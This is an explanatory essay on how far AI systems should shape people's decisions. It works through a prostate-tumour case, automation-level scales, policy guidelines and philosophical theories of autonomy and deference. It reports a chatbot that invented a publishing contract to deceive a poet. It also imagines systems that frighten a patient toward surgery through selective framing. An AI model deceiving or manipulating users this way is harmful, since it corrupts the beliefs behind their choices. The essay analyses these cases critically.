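# Setting Acceptable Limits on AI Influence over Human Decisions

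## What is at stake when an AI system helps a person decide?

AI influence over human decisions is the effect that an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output has on what people believe, want and choose. A navigation app picks a route and the driver takes it. A bank's software scores a loan application before the loan officer opens the file. A chatbot tells a student which degree to take. In each case a person still makes the decision, at least formally, and the debate over limits is about what other conditions must be met for that person's role to be meaningful.

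The value usually at stake is personal autonomy. Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, describes it as a person's effective capacity for self-governance, meaning the capacity to act on beliefs, values, motivations and reasons that are in some relevant sense their own. Philosophers disagree about what "their own" means. Engineers also call a machine autonomous when it runs without supervision. Tampere University's *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?* points out that some machines have this "functional autonomy", as do bees and buffaloes, but that human autonomy is something more. Using "autonomy" only for people and "level of automation" for machines avoids confusion.

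### One decision, five jobs for the machine

Suppose a man has a low-risk prostate tumour, and he and his doctor both use an AI system to help decide what to do. He can have surgery, which removes the tumour but may leave him with lasting side effects, or he can choose monitoring, which means regular tests and treatment only if the tumour changes. He has a reason to choose surgery if he cannot sleep knowing the cancer is there, and a reason to wait if he dreads the side effects more than the tests.

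That system could do quite different jobs. It might only supply facts about what each option involves and how similar patients have fared. It might rank the options, with surgery first. It might recommend surgery outright. It might set a default by preparing a surgery referral that needs only the doctor's signature. Or it might book the operation and send the man a date, and the booking would stand unless he or the doctor cancelled it.

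Each job on that list generally leaves the man with a little less of the work of deciding, but the amount of work the AI does can be a very poor measure of its influence on him. A selection of frightening facts may move him further than an honest recommendation that he can question.

### Levels of automation

Researchers use scales to describe how people and machines divide work. One, by Endsley and Kiris, has five levels. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to software development, and that version is easy to apply to the tumour case.

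| Level | The person | The AI system | In the tumour case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Decides and acts | No part | Man and doctor talk it over without the system |
| Decision support | Decides and acts | Suggests | Facts, a ranking or a recommendation |
| Consensual | Decides, and must sign off | Acts, subject to sign-off | A prepared referral awaits the doctor's signature |
| Monitored | May veto | Decides and acts | The booking stands unless someone cancels it |
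| Full automation | No part | Decides and acts | The system books the operation and nobody checks |

Choudhuri and colleagues single out two steps on this scale. The "action boundary", between decision support and consensual automation, is where the AI goes from advising to producing something. The "decision-making boundary", between consensual and monitored automation, is where the person's sign-off becomes optional. To learn how much automation people would accept, they surveyed professional developers at Microsoft and sorted 1,535 written answers from 448 of them by the level of automation each answer accepted. Most developers accepted AI-made work under their own oversight. Those who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI act on it, while those who identified with a task were less willing to let AI make the decisions. Developers were more willing to hand over decisions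 when the task was more demanding.

The finding about demanding tasks is worrying if it also applies to medicine, where the hardest choices tend to matter most to the patient. It may not apply, because it is based on stated preferences about software work at a single company, and a developer can usually fix the code later if a delegated decision turns out badly.

The scale also has a large gap, because it records who took each step but not how the man came to want what he chose. Supplying facts, ranking and recommending all count as decision support, so three of the five jobs share one level. Suppose one version of the system describes monitoring as "regular checks, with surgery still open to you later" and another describes it as "leaving the cancer untreated". In both cases the system suggests and the man decides, so the scale doesn't distinguish them. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting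 in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that by ranking paths and formatting options, an AI system can make one future look desirable and reachable and others less noticeable, even while every option stays formally open.

Five levels cannot capture the many ways a person and an AI system can share a decision, even when the human stays in charge. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers on decision-making with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and kept only systems whose output a human reviews or works with. They found 17 recurring ways of dividing the roles between person and model. They then tried these out on real clinical diagnostic cases and found that the choice of role could change both the model's output and the resulting decision.

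A level of automation also does not show why the person accepted it. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) distinguishes people who must rely on a system to avoid exclusion from people who gradually come to rely on it through overconfidence or fatigue. The doctor may sign prepared referrals because the hospital accepts no other kind, or because the doctor is tired at the end of the day. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports a further criticism from human-factors research, that the levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome.

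An assistant can do a lot unprompted and still answer to its user at every point the user cares about. The single ladder cannot show this, because on it whatever the machine gains, the person loses. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents for advance care planning (in which people decide now what care they would want if they could no longer speak), plots the agent's independence and the human's control on separate axes. Some of the roles participants described were high on both.

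### Who decides, and about whom

The man with the tumour is deciding for himself. His doctor, when she chooses which treatments to offer him, is a professional deciding about someone else. The person a professional decides about is in a third position, and may never see the AI system. What supports the autonomy of a person in one of these positions can reduce the autonomy of a person in another.

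Advance care planning is a good example of what is at stake for people making their own decisions. Participants in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* imagined an AI agent that draws out a user's values with questions such as "What if you were suffering in that condition?" They also imagined it acting as a legal proxy, upholding the user's earlier wishes in a conflict or in the user's absence. A patient's own values would then govern his care after he can no longer state them, and a daughter who would otherwise have spoken for him would have less say. It is debatable whether this reduces her autonomy, since the decisions are about his life.

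An AI system can also fail the person who turns to it. Ji retells the story of a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts and showed them to a chatbot. Over some months the chatbot went from praising the poems to claiming that it had negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and it named a place in his town where he could meet an agent and sign. There was no agent and no contract. The guard had made each of his plans himself, without being forced, but he had based them on false beliefs.

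Suppose an AI system reads the records of a man with a tumour before his appointment and recommends surgery to his doctor, with the supporting evidence. The doctor is now better informed and freer to practise the medicine she believes in. But if she tells the man only that surgery is recommended, and not how close the alternatives were, he decides with less information than a slower conversation would have given him.

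Court risk scores are the usual example of how AI-assisted decisions affect the person being decided about. Hertie School's *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem* describes two distinct harms from these scores. Judges may feel pressure to conform to the score, and the court judges defendants partly by the behaviour of other people with similar profiles. The paper argues that these harms could happen but does not measure them. Its argument does show that they need different remedies. A court could help its judges by reminding them that they are free to depart from the score, but it would still be judging defendants partly by other people's behaviour.

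A person who is the subject of a decision needs a different kind of help. Research on "recourse" tries to tell people whom an algorithm has turned down what they would have to change to get a different answer. This gives applicants a way to act and limits an institution's freedom to refuse without explanation. Ji considers this a major advance but objects that it starts too late, after someone else has decided what people can apply for. Ji also criticizes research on human oversight for looking mostly at the professional using the system, when the more important question is whether the person being judged has room to understand and challenge the judgment. That seems right, and a patient can become the person being judged without noticing. If the hospital's system had scored the man as a poor candidate for monitoring, and his doctor had therefore never mentioned it, he would have "chosen"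 surgery when it was the only option presented to him.

### Two things a boundary can restrain

People who call for boundaries between AI and human decisions may mean one of two things. Some want to limit what an AI system may do to a decision-maker. In the tumour case, such a limit might forbid the system from describing monitoring in alarming language, or from preparing the referral before the man has heard about both options. It restricts the system and its developers to protect the person deciding.

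Others mean limits on when a person may overrule the AI. The hospital might require a doctor who departs from the recommendation to give written reasons or get a colleague's approval, or it might forbid overrides entirely. The usual justification is that the system makes fewer mistakes than the doctor, so each override is a risk to the patient. This justification is weaker when the patient is the one overriding. He may refuse an operation that every doctor and AI system recommends, and he is not making a mistake if he minds the side effects more than the average patient does.

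The two kinds of rule are independent. A hospital could require neutral wording and still forbid its doctors to disagree with the system, or it could let them overrule a system that frightens patients into surgery. International guidance leans towards keeping the override, with conditions. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), asks for mechanisms that let people safely override AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". This does not clearly cover a doctor who thinks the system is working well but disagrees with it about one patient.

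### What guidelines protect under the name of autonomy

Nearly every set of AI principles mentions human autonomy, but they treat it differently. Prunkl compared a number of them. The expert group that advised the European Commission wants no "unjustified coercion, deception, or manipulation". The OECD's 2019 wording called for a "capacity for human determination". A 2018 European statement on robotics and "autonomous" systems emphasises control over and knowledge about such systems, and the philosophers Floridi and Cowls want to protect human decision-making power. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, and the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI do not define the term. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues similarly found that the concept appears often in European regulation but has no agreed definition there.

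The OECD has since changed its wording. Its current Recommendation, revised in 2024, lists "autonomy of individuals" among the values to respect and calls for a "capacity for human agency and oversight", a phrase closer to the language of control than of self-determination.

If anything, Prunkl's comparison understates the mixture, because a single document can contain several of these ideas. The European document in her comparison is *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. Under the heading *Respect for human autonomy*, the group first demands that people keep "full and effective self-determination over themselves". It also rules out manipulating and "herding" people, calls for human oversight of work processes, and asks that AI support the creation of meaningful work. A company could meet any one of these demands and fail the others.

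Prunkl divides autonomy into two parts. *Authenticity* means that a person's beliefs, values, motivations and reasons are their own and not the product of manipulative or distorting influences. *Agency* means that the person can act on those beliefs and values, which requires meaningful options. On this account, policy writers who worry about manipulation are defending authenticity, and those who want humans to keep control are defending agency.

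She lists three kinds of risk to authenticity. The first is manipulation, an often covert influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making, as when a system detects that the man is anxious and puts the word "cancer" in every message. The second is adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want whatever is on offer. For example, an app that keeps showing him surgical clinics may leave him with no interest in monitoring. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a computer's suggestions, could make this worse. The third is deception, along with the slower shaping of beliefs, as when a platform's algorithm amplifies conspiracy theories.

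She lists four risks under agency. People can lose opportunities, as when a racially biased algorithm keeps patients from getting health care. They can lose basic freedoms, for instance to large-scale surveillance. They can lose the competence to decide if they routinely hand medical or financial decisions to a machine. And they can suffer paternalism, a well-meant infringement of their autonomy against their will. In 2022, she thought fully paternalistic AI was mostly a future concern, though critics had already raised the worry about health apps.

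Some cases do not fit neatly into one category. A man who has let an app make his medical choices for ten years may still have both treatments open to him but no longer be able to weigh one against the other. His options are intact, so it is odd to classify his problem as one of agency as she defines it. A lie can also do both kinds of damage. If the system falsely tells him that monitoring is unavailable, it gives him a false belief and in practice takes the option away.

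Still, the division explains why the level-of-automation scale shows so little about influence. The scale measures something close to agency (who decides, who acts and who can veto) but leaves out authenticity. A hospital could keep all its systems at decision support, with a human signature on each form, and its patients could still be making choices based on distorted beliefs.

The division between agency and authenticity also matters for policymakers, because rules that protect one may not protect the other. In Prunkl's example, measures against online manipulation do not give the passenger of a driverless car authority over the car, and giving passengers that authority does not prevent online manipulation. To protect agency, a policymaker has to name the options and freedoms that matter and be open about what the public gives up when they conflict. Authenticity is harder to write rules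 for. Parents, doctors and software all shape people's values, so a policymaker must first decide which outside influences on a person's beliefs and motives are permissible.

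## What makes a decision a person's own?

If every outside influence destroyed autonomy, nobody would have any. A theory of autonomy therefore has to distinguish influences that undermine a person's self-government from those that merely contribute to it, a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) calls extremely elusive. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction undermine self-government, but they disagree about why. Incompatibilists hold that people don't govern themselves if earlier causes fully determine their motives. That view offers little guidance about AI in particular, because such causes would undermine self-government equally whether they came from a chatbot or a parent.

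Suppose the man with the tumour starts out leaning towards monitoring, and most evenings for several months he talks to the AI system about his diagnosis. It tells him nothing false, but it keeps returning to how cancers spread and rarely mentions how slowly tumours like his tend to grow. His fear rises a little each week, and he eventually chooses surgery. He fully endorses the choice and is even glad of the fear, because he thinks he was too casual before. He understands both treatments as well as he ever did, so the doubt is about what Prunkl calls authenticity, that is, whether the fear that moves him is his own.

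### Frankfurt on wanting to want

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, observes that people want to have some desires and to be rid of others. He calls a desire to do something, such as smoke, a first-order desire, and a desire about a desire a second-order desire. A person's will, in his terms, is the desire that moves them to act. Someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has a *second-order volition*. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but does not want the craving to move him to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

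Frankfurt compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates it, fights it and loses, and can truthfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The "wanton" addict does not care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would restore it if it faded. His will is not free, because the craving would move him even if he wanted to resist it, but he takes the drug freely, because the craving is also the desire he wants to act on.

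Frankfurt was writing about free will and moral responsibility, and later extended the view to autonomy. The man with the tumour resembles the willing addict. He wants to be rid of the cancer and to avoid the side effects, and he wants the first desire to determine his choice. On Frankfurt's account the choice is his own, and the months of conversation make no difference.

The people who built the system can still be responsible even if the man's decision was his own. In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that somebody deliberately made the willing addict dependent on the drug, and says that both of them may then be fully responsible for the drug-taking. He compares them to two people who flick different switches for the same light at the same moment. If a developer designed the system to frighten patients into surgery, the man's ownership of his decision would not excuse the developer.

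Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, pointed out that a second-order volition is just one more desire, so Frankfurt's theory has to explain why it represents the person any better than the others do. Someone might care as little about his second-order desires as the wanton cares about his first-order ones. If a third-order desire has to back up the second-order one, a fourth has to back up the third, and so on without end. Frankfurt had anticipated this and said that a person can stop the series by identifying "decisively" with a desire. Watson thought this arbitrary. He added that if decisive commitment makes a desire someone's own, the hierarchy of desires does not explain what makes it so.

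Frankfurt's later answer uses an analogy with arithmetic. As lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe it, someone who has checked a sum several times may decide that it needs no further checking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* summarizes his view that a commitment is decisive when a person makes it without reservation and sees no reason to keep deliberating. The person may be mistaken, but stopping there is not arbitrary. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters accepts that Frankfurt's later ideas end the regress but denies that they give sufficient grounds for personhood.

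Even if the reply ends the regress, it doesn't help much with the tumour case, because fear can remove a person's reservations. If a system frightened the man a little, he might be torn, and Frankfurt could then doubt that either desire was fully his, but if it frightened him thoroughly, he could end up wholehearted and pass Frankfurt's test.

### Watson on values, Bratman on plans

Watson separates wanting from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, even though he sees nothing good in doing so. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that he would put forward, in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. A free agent can act on those values. A person acts unfreely when motives from some other source move him to act against his own judgment.

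Some attitudes seem to be values but are not. Someone brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may still recoil from it after he has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. Watson also noticed that a desire can "colour" a person's judgment, so that he sincerely thinks something is worthwhile while he has the desire but regrets it afterwards. Alcohol and drugs can have the same effect.

The man's fear could be affecting his judgment in this way. If he calmed down over a fortnight away from the system and went back to preferring monitoring, Watson could reasonably say that surgery was not what he really valued. Watson could not say this if the conversations had changed the man's settled view of which risks are worth taking. But a man who talks to the system every evening may never have the cool moment he needs to find out which has happened.

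On Michael Bratman's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a self-governed action must also fit the person's more or less long-term plans. Suppose the man had been planning two years of travel, still wants to go, and has not noticed that the operation may get in the way. His choice then conflicts with a plan that is more stable than his mood. One frightening evening would rarely change such a plan, but months of conversation might. Once he had rearranged his life around the operation, his choice would no longer conflict with Bratman's condition.

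### The contented victim

Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman all look at how a person's attitudes fit together, not at where they came from. Alfred Mele wrote a story to show what is wrong with this approach, and Cyr discusses the story at length in *Why Compatibilists Must Be Internalists*. In the story, Beth is one of the kindest people on Earth, and became so through years of effort. Chuck enjoys killing people, and deliberately hardened himself until he felt no guilt. One night a team of psychologists erases Beth's values and implants Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, thinks it over, finds that the desire fits everything she now values, and kills him that afternoon. The psychologists change her back while she sleeps the next night.

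On the day of the killing, Beth has no reservations, and her values match Chuck's. If responsibility depends only on a person's psychology at the time, the two are equally responsible, which is hard to believe.

In a passage that Cyr quotes, Frankfurt accepts that a manipulator may give someone a whole new character and that this person is then morally responsible for the conduct it leads to, since circumstances outside our control shape all of us anyway. Mele answers that Chuck helped to make himself what he is and Beth did not. Cyr takes a middle position, arguing that two people can both meet the threshold for responsibility and still differ in how responsible they are, and that Beth had less control than Chuck because her character that day was entirely a matter of bad luck.

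These arguments are about blame and may not apply to autonomy. Someone could blame Beth and still deny that she was running her own life that day. The tumour case is also much milder, because nobody erased the man's values and he had months in which to object. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes a family of views on which it matters whether a change in someone's attitudes bypassed their capacities for control over their mental life. The overnight swap bypassed all of Beth's capacities. A conversation usually engages a person's judgment at least in part, though steady repetition can change the attitudes of someone who never stops to ask whether he agrees.

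### Responding to reasons

Another way to rule out cases like Beth's is to ask how a person's motives connect with the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists John Martin Fischer, Mark Ravizza and Susan Wolf among the philosophers who do this. On their accounts, people govern themselves only if their motives, or the mental processes behind them, respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what they do.

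Fischer and Ravizza are concerned mainly with moral responsibility. In *Responsibility and Self Expression*, Fischer argues that responsibility requires only "guidance control", which a person can have without being able to do anything else. For example, a fail-safe device might be set to make the man choose surgery if he were about to choose monitoring. If he chooses surgery unprompted, the device never acts. He could not have chosen monitoring, but the device played no part in his decision, so its presence is no reason to excuse him.

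One could test whether the man with the tumour is responding to reasons by asking how he would react if his next test result were clearly reassuring. If he would think again, his fear still depends on the evidence. If he would dismiss the result, or find something in it to be alarmed about, his fear no longer depends on the evidence and the decision is hard to call his own. Cases in between are debatable, because "wide enough" is not a precise standard.

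Wolf also requires that a person be able to tell right from wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Autonomy: Normative* describes this requirement as generally out of favour.

Reasons include values as well as facts, and a small calculation shows why that causes difficulty. Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, use decision theory to split a choice into the probabilities a person assigns, the value she puts on each outcome, and the rule she uses to combine them. In their example, a woman choosing health insurance thinks she has a 20% chance of health problems. The first two columns of numbers are theirs, and the other two follow by arithmetic.

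| Plan | Value if ill (20%) | Value if well (80%) | Expected value | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | 6 | 3 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Basic | 4 | 5 | 4.8 | 4 |
| None | 0 | 10 | 8.0 | 0 |

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to buy insurance. She buys none if she goes by expected value, but she buys the basic plan if she tries to make the worst result as good as possible. Her beliefs about her health and her feelings about each outcome are the same either way. An AI system could therefore change her decision without giving her a single false belief, by getting her to dwell on the worst case instead of the likely one. Most people would agree that a false belief about the odds would undermine her decision. It is much less obvious that a new attitude to risk would, since many sensible people are cautious.

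Critics worry that this invites paternalism. If autonomy depends on seeing the right reasons, somebody has to say which reasons are right, and a doctor who thinks the operation foolish may conclude that the man is unfit to choose it. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, sees the wish to avoid paternalism as part of the appeal of *procedural* accounts, which he calls formal. On these accounts, a person's autonomy depends on how her attitudes fit together or came about, whatever she values and whether or not she can recognise good reasons. Frankfurt's account is procedural. *Substantive* accounts require particular values, attitudes or abilities.

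Knutzen defends the view that autonomy requires certain abilities. One theory might count Adam and Eve as autonomous only if they leave the forbidden fruit alone, while another might require that they be able to appreciate the reasons for and against eating it. Someone who holds the second theory can accept that they ate it autonomously. In the same way, a reasons-responsive theorist can accept that the man chose surgery autonomously, provided he could still appreciate the reasons for monitoring. Knutzen also thinks it arbitrary to care whether a person has the facts but not whether she can recognise what is valuable.

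The danger remains, since whoever assesses the man's abilities may simply dislike his choice. But a limit on AI influence need not restrict him. For example, a rule could require the system to give reassuring evidence along with alarming evidence, and he could still have the operation.

### Christman on how the motive arose

John Christman's account is also procedural, but it considers how a motive arose. It asks whether a person would feel alienated from the motive after reflecting on that history. The man's present enthusiasm does not settle this, because he has endorsed his fear without knowing how it grew. *Reflective endorsement* is more demanding, because it means accepting a motive after learning how it arose and thinking it over.

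Suppose the patient saw the full record of the conversations, with the alarming passages marked and the missing facts added. On Christman's account, the choice would not be his own if he then said that the system had scared him into the operation, however sure of it he had been the day before, but it would be if he said that he had needed a scare. The test is hypothetical, so there can be an answer even if he never sees the record.

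The contented victim is also a problem for Christman, because a thorough indoctrinator would teach the victim to approve of indoctrination. Christman therefore requires that the reflection itself work properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups him with philosophers who tie autonomy to the ability to evaluate one's motives in light of everything else one believes and wants. On their view, if training robbed someone of the ability to question her own attitudes, her "programmers" would be in charge and her approval would not count. This handles extreme cases, but Christman must still explain why some influences impair reflection and others don't. The encyclopedia describes accounts that merely stipulate the difference as incomplete.

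The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different difficulty, which is that a person may endorse a desire but reject how others gave it to him. After reading the record, the man might be furious with the system and still glad to be having the operation. It seems right to say that the decision is his and that the system should not have treated him that way. If so, a limit on AI influence may have to forbid some methods even when the resulting decisions pass every test of autonomy.

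### Relational accounts and the charge of accepting oppression

Procedural accounts also face a political objection. A woman whose upbringing taught her that her own interests come last may think hard about her life and endorse it completely. Content-neutral theories such as Marilyn Friedman's allow that even someone committed to the life of a slave could be autonomous. Critics think this makes oppression look acceptable. People adapt their wishes to what their circumstances allow, and Kempt and colleagues warn that a society could be full of people who each appear autonomous but remain emotionally and socially subjugated.

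Relational accounts, which Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's 2000 work made influential, treat a person's relationships as part of what makes her autonomous or prevents her from being so. In his later work, Paul Benson holds that she needs a sense of her own worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains such views by noting that other people can keep someone from developing the self-respect or self-trust she needs to form her own point of view. Marina Oshana goes further and holds that autonomy requires suitable social circumstances. On her view, even a person with excellent powers of reflection lacks autonomy if her surroundings do not let her live by her conclusions.

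Suppose the system in the tumour case reminded the man, whenever he mentioned feeling well, that patients often misjudge their own condition. This may be fair to say once, but after months of it he may no longer trust himself on any medical question. On Benson's account, his choice would then be suspect even though he is wholehearted about it. Oshana's account concerns his position, such as whether he has a doctor with time to talk and whether he could stop using the system and still get good care.

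Defenders of procedural accounts can reply that substantive requirements have also done harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have denied autonomy to members of oppressed groups for failing to meet some criterion of autonomous agency. Telling the self-sacrificing woman that her considered choices aren't really hers gives others one more reason to ignore her. We can condemn her upbringing as unjust without telling her that. This reply seems to me the harder one to answer when the decision is a patient's, because the patient has to live with the result.

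Kempt and colleagues add that a machine can sometimes support the kind of autonomy that relational theorists care about. If the man's family were pressing him to have the operation, a system that made him stop and ask himself what he wanted could help him more than his relatives do. Their main caveats are that machines lack capabilities humans bring to relationships and that people should not automate their relationships. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not test it on users.

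### Raz on options and independence

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), argues that autonomy depends on a person's circumstances in another way. A person needs the mental abilities to run a life, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. Adequacy depends on more than the number of options, since a choice of fifty surgeons adds little for a man deciding whether to have surgery at all.

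If the hospital offers monitoring and his doctor would support it, the man has the options he needs. His independence is less certain, because it depends on whether months of one-sided conversation count as manipulation, which philosophers define in different ways.

An obvious objection is that Raz treats fortunate circumstances as part of autonomy, when a prisoner may know her own mind as well as anyone. Christman would count such a prisoner as autonomous, because he holds that autonomy concerns a person's own capacities, whether or not her surroundings let her use them. A defender of Raz can answer that someone who governs only her thoughts governs very little of her life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a compromise in which people can be autonomous in either situation, but their autonomy is more robust where their surroundings support it. That fits the common view that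 personal autonomy comes in degrees, but a hospital must still make a yes-or-no decision about whether to operate.

### The verdicts compared

None of these philosophers set out to regulate chatbots, so the last column below is an inference from each account.

| Account | Is the man's choice of surgery autonomous? | Why | Implied limit on the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Yes | He wants his fear to move him and has no reservations | It must not move him by desires he rejects; it may shape which ones he accepts |
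| Watson | Yes, if he would still value surgery in a calm moment | Fear may be colouring his judgment | It must leave him time to calm down before he commits |
| Bratman | Yes, if surgery fits his long-term plans | Plans are steadier than moods | It must not steer him away from plans he still holds |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Yes, if good news could change his mind | His motives must respond to reasons | It must not harden him against contrary evidence |
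| Wolf | Yes, if he can also recognise which reasons are good ones | Self-government requires sound judgment of values | It must not damage his sense of what matters |
| Christman | Yes, if he would keep the fear after learning how it grew | The history of a motive counts | It may use only influence that he would accept on learning of it |
| Benson | Yes, if he still trusts and respects his own judgment | Self-worth is part of autonomy | It must not wear down his confidence in himself |
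| Oshana | Yes, if his social circumstances leave him in charge | Autonomy depends on surroundings | It must not leave him dependent on it for care or advice |
| Raz | Yes, if monitoring is open to him and nobody manipulated him | Options and independence are both necessary | It must not hide or close off options, or manipulate him |

The accounts agree on more than the table suggests. Under all of them, a person can be autonomous despite heavy influence, and a signed consent form is not enough to make a decision autonomous. If the man felt that fear was driving him to choose surgery against his better judgment, Frankfurt, Watson and Christman would all deny that he was governing himself. If the system had presented both treatments evenly and he had chosen surgery calmly, with monitoring available and his confidence intact, hardly anyone on the list would object to calling the decision his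 own.

Their disagreements change the verdict when nothing seems wrong to the man. If he is content now but would be horrified by the record of his conversations, Frankfurt accepts his choice and Christman does not. If the record would not bother him but no test result could ever reassure him, Christman could accept his choice as long as his ability to reflect were intact, while Fischer and Ravizza would doubt that he controlled it.

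Frankfurt's and Raz's accounts differ most if the hospital removed monitoring from the man's options before the conversations began and he never found out. Frankfurt says that a person who has unknowingly lost the freedom to act otherwise may have a will as free as it was before. Raz would deny that a man offered only one treatment had an adequate choice. A careful interview with the man could establish that the decision was his own on Frankfurt's account, but not on Raz's, because the man does not know what the hospital left out.

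## Is a person who follows AI advice still deciding for themselves?

Suppose the man with the tumour stops comparing treatments and asks his doctor to book surgery because he trusts the system's recommendation. This is *deference*, adopting another's judgment because it is theirs, without settling the question oneself. Almost everyone defers to pharmacists, accountants and weather forecasters. Although this looks like the opposite of self-government, a person who insisted on checking everything would have little time left to live by their own values.

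### Choosing to let someone else choose

Gerald Dworkin argued in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) that a person can defer to others and still be autonomous. Like Frankfurt, he places autonomy at a second level. He defines it as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values. A person who reflects in this way may conclude that someone else should choose. Dworkin therefore denies that autonomy requires "substantive independence", or making up one's own mind on each question. He holds that it does require "procedural independence", meaning that nobody has subverted the person's reflection by manipulation or deceit.

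Dworkin also doubted that more choice is always better, because choosing takes effort and makes people responsible for the result. A man worn out by his diagnosis may reasonably not want to compare treatments, and may fear blaming himself if the treatment he picks goes wrong.

Dworkin held that autonomy describes extended stretches of a life, so one delegated choice shows little about whether a person is autonomous. A person who delegated every decision for ten years would be a harder case, because he gives no clear point at which a habit of delegating becomes a failure to run one's own life.

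### Raz on when to follow an authority

Dworkin explains how deferring can be a person's own choice, but he does not explain when deferring is sensible. Raz offers a test for this, the normal justification thesis, in *The Morality of Freedom*. According to the thesis, one party normally has authority over another if the second would conform better to the reasons that already apply to him by accepting the first's directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. Raz had mainly governments in mind, but the idea extends easily to expert advice.

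Raz holds that an authority's directive replaces the follower's own judgment rather than being just one more consideration to weigh. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose an AI system correctly classifies 90 out of 100 tumours as slow-growing or dangerous, and a doctor correctly classifies 75. If she reads the system's answer but keeps her own whenever they differ, she will still be right 75 times. She can be right more than 90 times only if she is right more often than the system in the cases where she overrules it.

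Doctors may defer too little to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. By Raz's test, the physicians had good reason to give the model's answers more weight, at least on written cases like these.

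This kind of authority varies by person and subject. Raz gives the example of an expert pharmacologist, who may have no reason to accept the government's authority on drug safety, even though most other people have reason to. Similarly, an AI system could be an authority on prostate tumours for a patient but not for a specialist with greater expertise.

### Medical facts and what they are worth to the patient

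The man cannot estimate for himself how likely his tumour is to spread. If the system estimates this well, he follows his own reasons better by believing it, so deferring to it about the facts easily passes Raz's test.

The treatment decision also depends on how much he would mind the side effects. Suppose, again with invented figures, that surgery carries a 15% risk of lasting incontinence and leaves a 1% risk that the cancer spreads, while monitoring carries a 3% risk of spread and no risk of incontinence. If the spread of the cancer counts as a harm of 100 and incontinence as a harm of *w* to this man, the expected harm is 0.15*w* + 1 for surgery and 3 for monitoring, so surgery is better for him only if *w* is below about 13. Two men who accept the same medical figures from the same system can therefore need opposite advice. Surgery is better for a man who would mind incontinence a tenth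 as much as the spread of his cancer, but monitoring is better if he would mind it a fifth as much.

The system might try to estimate *w* from the choices of similar patients. But Raz's thesis concerns reasons that a person already has, and the man may have no settled view of incontinence until he thinks about living with it. If so, *w* does not yet have a value for the system to estimate. Raz also held, most explicitly in later work, that a better record can give an adviser authority only on questions where acting correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. Choosing whom to marry and which bodily harms to risk are plausible exceptions.

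Patients often predict their own feelings badly, and the man may dread incontinence now but find in two years that he copes with it. He can defer to the system about how other men have coped, because that is a question of fact. Whether his present dread should count for less because it may fade is a question of value, which he cannot answer from data on other patients.

A bare recommendation hides this distinction. "Have surgery" depends on some value of *w*, perhaps that of an average patient or of whoever wrote the treatment guideline, and a man who accepts it defers on his own values without knowing it. The system could tell him that surgery is better unless he thinks incontinence would be more than about an eighth as bad as the spread of his cancer. He could then leave all the medical questions to the system and make the remaining judgment himself.

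### Autonomy within a domain

Raz's test compares results and largely leaves out how repeated deference affects the person who defers. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) examines this effect using the concept of domain-specific autonomy, the capacity to govern one's own actions within a particular area of skill or expertise. It requires skilled competence and authentically formed values. A doctor could lose this autonomy in diagnosis and still govern the rest of her life as well as before.

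They first argue that AI systems seldom come with warnings of failure. A radiologist, by contrast, can see that a patient has breathed during a scan and knows the image will be unreliable, and a pilot trains for each warning light. AI systems become less reliable on cases unlike their training data, but the user usually cannot tell which cases those are, and a system can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

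Raz uses arithmetic to show that a small mistake can be easier to spot than a large one. If exactly one number in a long column has a decimal fraction and the total has none, anyone can see that the total is wrong. A total that is off by thousands may look fine until someone adds up the column again. A person can follow an authority and still make exceptions for its clear mistakes, but when an AI system gives no signal when it fails, few of its mistakes are clear. Buijsman and colleagues conclude that users of such a system cannot reliably track whether their decisions serve their own values. Some over-rely on it and accept wrong advice, while others under-rely on it and reject correct advice.

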